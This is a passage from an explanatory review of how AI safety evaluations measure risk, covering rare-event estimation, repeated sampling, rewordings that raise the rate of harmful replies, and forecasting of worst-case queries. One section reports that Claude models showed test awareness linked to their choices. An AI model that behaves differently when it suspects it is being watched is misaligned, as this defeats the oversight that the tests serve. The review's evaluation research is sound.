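| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| How the researchers prompted the model, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.18% |

The share of papers that stated every relevant setting rose only from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. When a paper omits a setting, a reader can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from a test with reasoning switched off, though the researchers may still have made a serious effort. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. The median paper used a model well behind the best one available at the estimated time of testing.

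Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to illustrate how much these choices could matter. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and reasoning, to reach an illustrative figure of 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements from the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the loss from weak elicitation alone could be much smaller.

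### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-reported test with strong elicitation depends on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post (cheema, 2026), discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior in which Anthropic examined the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found awareness of being tested linked to a specific choice or action, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

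This weakens any inference from the model's outputs. If suspecting a test changes what a model does, good behavior or a low score in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. But a model can suspect a test and still try as hard as it would anywhere else, so the 43% figure isn't evidence of a hidden ability. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might suspect that real requests are tests too.

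cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The obvious way to find out is to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results.

But testers learn little from the comparison if the model still identifies the task as a likely test after they remove the obvious signs. They would then have to make the tasks more realistic, or alter the model's internal states to make this identification less likely and check that the change didn't affect its ability in other ways.

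## Which measure fits which threat?

How much a test shows about a threat depends on what access people have to the model and how much effort they can spend. The table lists a suitable measure for each of five cases.

| Who | Quantity that matters | Measure | Errs high or low | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user who asks once | Chance that one reply contains the answer | Free generation with the company's own settings, averaged over realistic questions | Either, if the test questions differ from users' questions | Other wordings |
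| A persistent user | Chance of at least one usable answer in *k* tries | Repeated sampling, with several wordings | Usually low | Prompts that no tester tried |
| A provider serving millions | Expected number of harmful replies | Estimates and forecasts of rare outputs | Either | Rare kinds of request |
| Someone holding the weights | Best result within their budget | Fine-tuning and tools, then written or practical tasks | Usually low | Later methods and data |
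| An auditor asking what the weights contain | Margin over a model that never learned the material | Probes, teacher-forced likelihood and retraining, each with a baseline | High without a baseline, low if the method misses something | Whether anyone can use the material |

Multiple choice is missing from the table because real users rarely give a model a list of options. An auditor can still use it as a quick first screen and as a test of recognition.

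### From one question to the weights

If the threat is a user who asks once, the tester should sample replies using the company's instructions and filters, and count how often the answer appears.

Choosing the questions is harder. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, the version most likely to get a harmful reply raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving one from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A typical rewording matters less, but a tester who used only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000 for users who phrased the question that way.

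A persistent user can ask again and keep the best reply. Leak@k and extraction probability measure this risk for forgotten facts and memorized passages. Angell and colleagues measured it for harmful replies, using 313 questions and five small, safety-trained open models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

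An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and over 10,000 samples even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of the questions by mistake. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, its mistakes can explain at most Olmo's 17.9%, so most of the rise for Llama is real.

Someone with the weights can train the model, so the tester has to train it too, with a similar budget. Researchers who study elicitation try to establish whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one, but the difference hardly matters for this threat as long as the attacker could get similar training data. The result still tends to underestimate what attackers could eventually do, because published weights stay available while people find better ways to use them.

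An auditor has to separate what the weights already held from what the test added. The auditor can show that the weights held the material by comparing the model with one that never learned it. Showing that the material is absent is harder, because a given probe may miss hidden knowledge.

### The arithmetic of scale

If a model gives a harmful reply with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one in *n* replies is

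1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number is n × p. Take a *p* of one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 samples has a 1% chance of including such a reply, so the model will almost always pass. In 100,000 replies the chance is 63%. In a million it is 99.995%, and the provider should expect about ten. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general conclusion that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

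*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a reply with a probability of one in a million would appear 2,500 times a day if every message carried the same risk. But most messages don't carry that risk, and if only one in 10,000 raises the dangerous topic, the expected number falls to one every four days, or about 90 a year. A provider therefore needs to know how often people raise the topic as well as how the model replies.

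The risk can also be concentrated in a few unusual queries. If ten queries in a million each have a 10% chance of a harmful reply and the rest have almost none, the provider should expect one harmful reply per million queries. But a tester who draws 1,000 queries at random has only a 1% chance of picking any of the ten.

### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words, to three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion strings of each kind through each model. They then chose tokens that were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion strings, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

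The best methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a changed distribution in which the rare result is common, then corrects for the change:

P(result) = average over the changed inputs of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × (1 if the result occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input *x* before and after the change. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs triggers the result, and the change makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. The result then appears in one draw out of ten, and each appearance counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

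Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds a triggering input. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation, which needs no such input because it fits a distribution to the models' internal numbers and extends it into the tail. It was less accurate than importance sampling but still beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a new extrapolation method and found that the best choice depends on which errors matter more. Their method performed best or nearly so when over- and underestimates mattered about equally. When underestimates mattered much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

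In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied commercial models and tried to predict, from a small test, how likely the worst of many queries was to produce a harmful behavior. For each test query, they computed the probability *p* that one sampled reply would show the behavior, even if no reply in the test did. They converted each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten highest scores. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher, and extended the line to a larger number of queries.

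The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of *p* by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is −4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about −3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful reply about once in 2,400 tries.

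The queries sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in only 34% of cases, so the errors were mostly on the cautious side. But the average miss was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

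In most of these tests, *p* was the teacher-forced likelihood of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and searched them for a telltale word. The average forecast error fell to a factor of 1.5, though probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred samples may also be easier to forecast.

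The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on toxic prompts from real chatbot conversations to forecast the risk that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Such errors can occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion prompts from users would include about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts carries no information about these. The 2025 forecasts may have avoided this problem because the queries about each substance all came from one model following one instruction.

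Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases fall on the forecast line. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The method needs a safeguard, because fine-tuning can also make a model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous. When they left the safeguard out, the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

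A more realistic set of queries should also help. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests an unreleased model on a sample of real conversations with its earlier models. But past conversations can't include uses that begin only after the release.

In other recent work, Angell and colleagues estimate *p* itself with fewer samples by applying importance sampling to replies instead of queries. They sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. That test was fairly easy because they split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups.

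Liu and colleagues avoid the less safe version. Their program writes many replies at once, periodically dropping some of the common kinds and copying the ones that seem to be heading toward the rare result. If it makes ten copies of a partial reply that stands for 1% of the total probability, each copy stands for 0.1%, so the total is unchanged. The estimate is right on average whichever replies the program copies, though a single run can still miss the rare result. Both methods rely on the model's internal states, so outside testers can't use them on a closed model.

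### One success or many in a row

Some threats, such as getting a password or a private address out of a model, require only one successful try. Others, such as running a long attack or growing a virus in a laboratory, require many steps to go right. If a model succeeds half the time, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 6% chance of succeeding in all four, so the same model can look very capable or nearly useless depending on the statistic used.

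A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake 54% of the time, and 100 steps only 5% of the time. If someone can spot each mistake and have the model retry that step once, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 91%. A test of a long task should therefore allow retries where a real attacker could tell that a step had failed.

Current models are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five got 96–98% right on a single try and succeeded at least once on every family. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and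 succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 points.

These rates don't apply directly to dangerous work. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on the models' weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models might do better on text-only tasks.

An unreliable model is less likely to complete a long attack, which protects people, but a provider also can't rely on it to refuse every harmful request. A model that refuses 99.99% of harmful requests still complies with 100 in every million.

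### Judging the weights or judging the use

Suppose a model's weights contain dangerous knowledge that no user has ever extracted. People who would still call the model dangerous can argue that access changes. Somebody may steal the weights, or the company may start selling fine-tuning, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Attacks also improve, so a test of what users can do today may be out of date in a year. Wu and Hilton add that inputs that are extremely rare in training can become much more common in use, especially if an adversary chooses them.

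People who would call the model safe can reply that knowledge does no harm until somebody uses it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is in the weights, but no one will see it by sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search for a behavior can find cases too rare to come up in practice. Judging a model by what its weights contain would also penalize it for much of the biology that makes it useful to a doctor. Trials with real people, such as the laboratory trial with beginners, come closer to measuring the harm.

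Neither way of judging a model works for every release, because chat users can't train the model further but people with its weights can. In the Llama model that Doshi and Stickland treated with RMU, prompting recovered little of the biology, but further training recovered almost all of it. Judging this model by its weights would overstate the risk if a company offered it only through a chat window, while judging it by what chat users could do would understate the risk if the company published it.

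Both standards can also understate the danger. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use the biology filtered out of their training data once the prompt supplied it, and a trial with beginners does not test experts.

The two positions differ partly over how long a safety claim has to hold. For a closed model over the next few months, the better standard is what people can do with it, provided the company repeats its tests whenever it changes the model or its tools. A claim about published weights has to hold against every later attacker, so what the weights contain should count for more. If someone might steal a closed model, its developer needs both kinds of evidence and an estimate of how likely theft is.

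### What to report when measures disagree

A high score should count against a model for every threat in which attackers have at least as much access as the tester and put in at least as much effort. A low score should count in its favor only if the tester at least matched the attacker on both. For the Llama model, the report would give two WMDP biology scores instead of an average, which would apply to neither group of users. It would list 21% for people who can only chat with the model, noting that guessing would score 25%, and 72% for anyone with the weights.

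Before applying this rule, the tester should check that the disagreement doesn't come from lucky guesses, broken writing or surface cues. Each figure should therefore appear with its baseline, the prompt, the decoding scheme, the number of tries and the access required. Where a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, the tester should prefer an estimate that tends to be too high, as Parulekar and Liu suggest for audits of catastrophic risks.

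A result of zero needs an upper limit based on the number of samples. If none of 1,000 samples is harmful, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3,000 harmful replies per million queries of the same kind.
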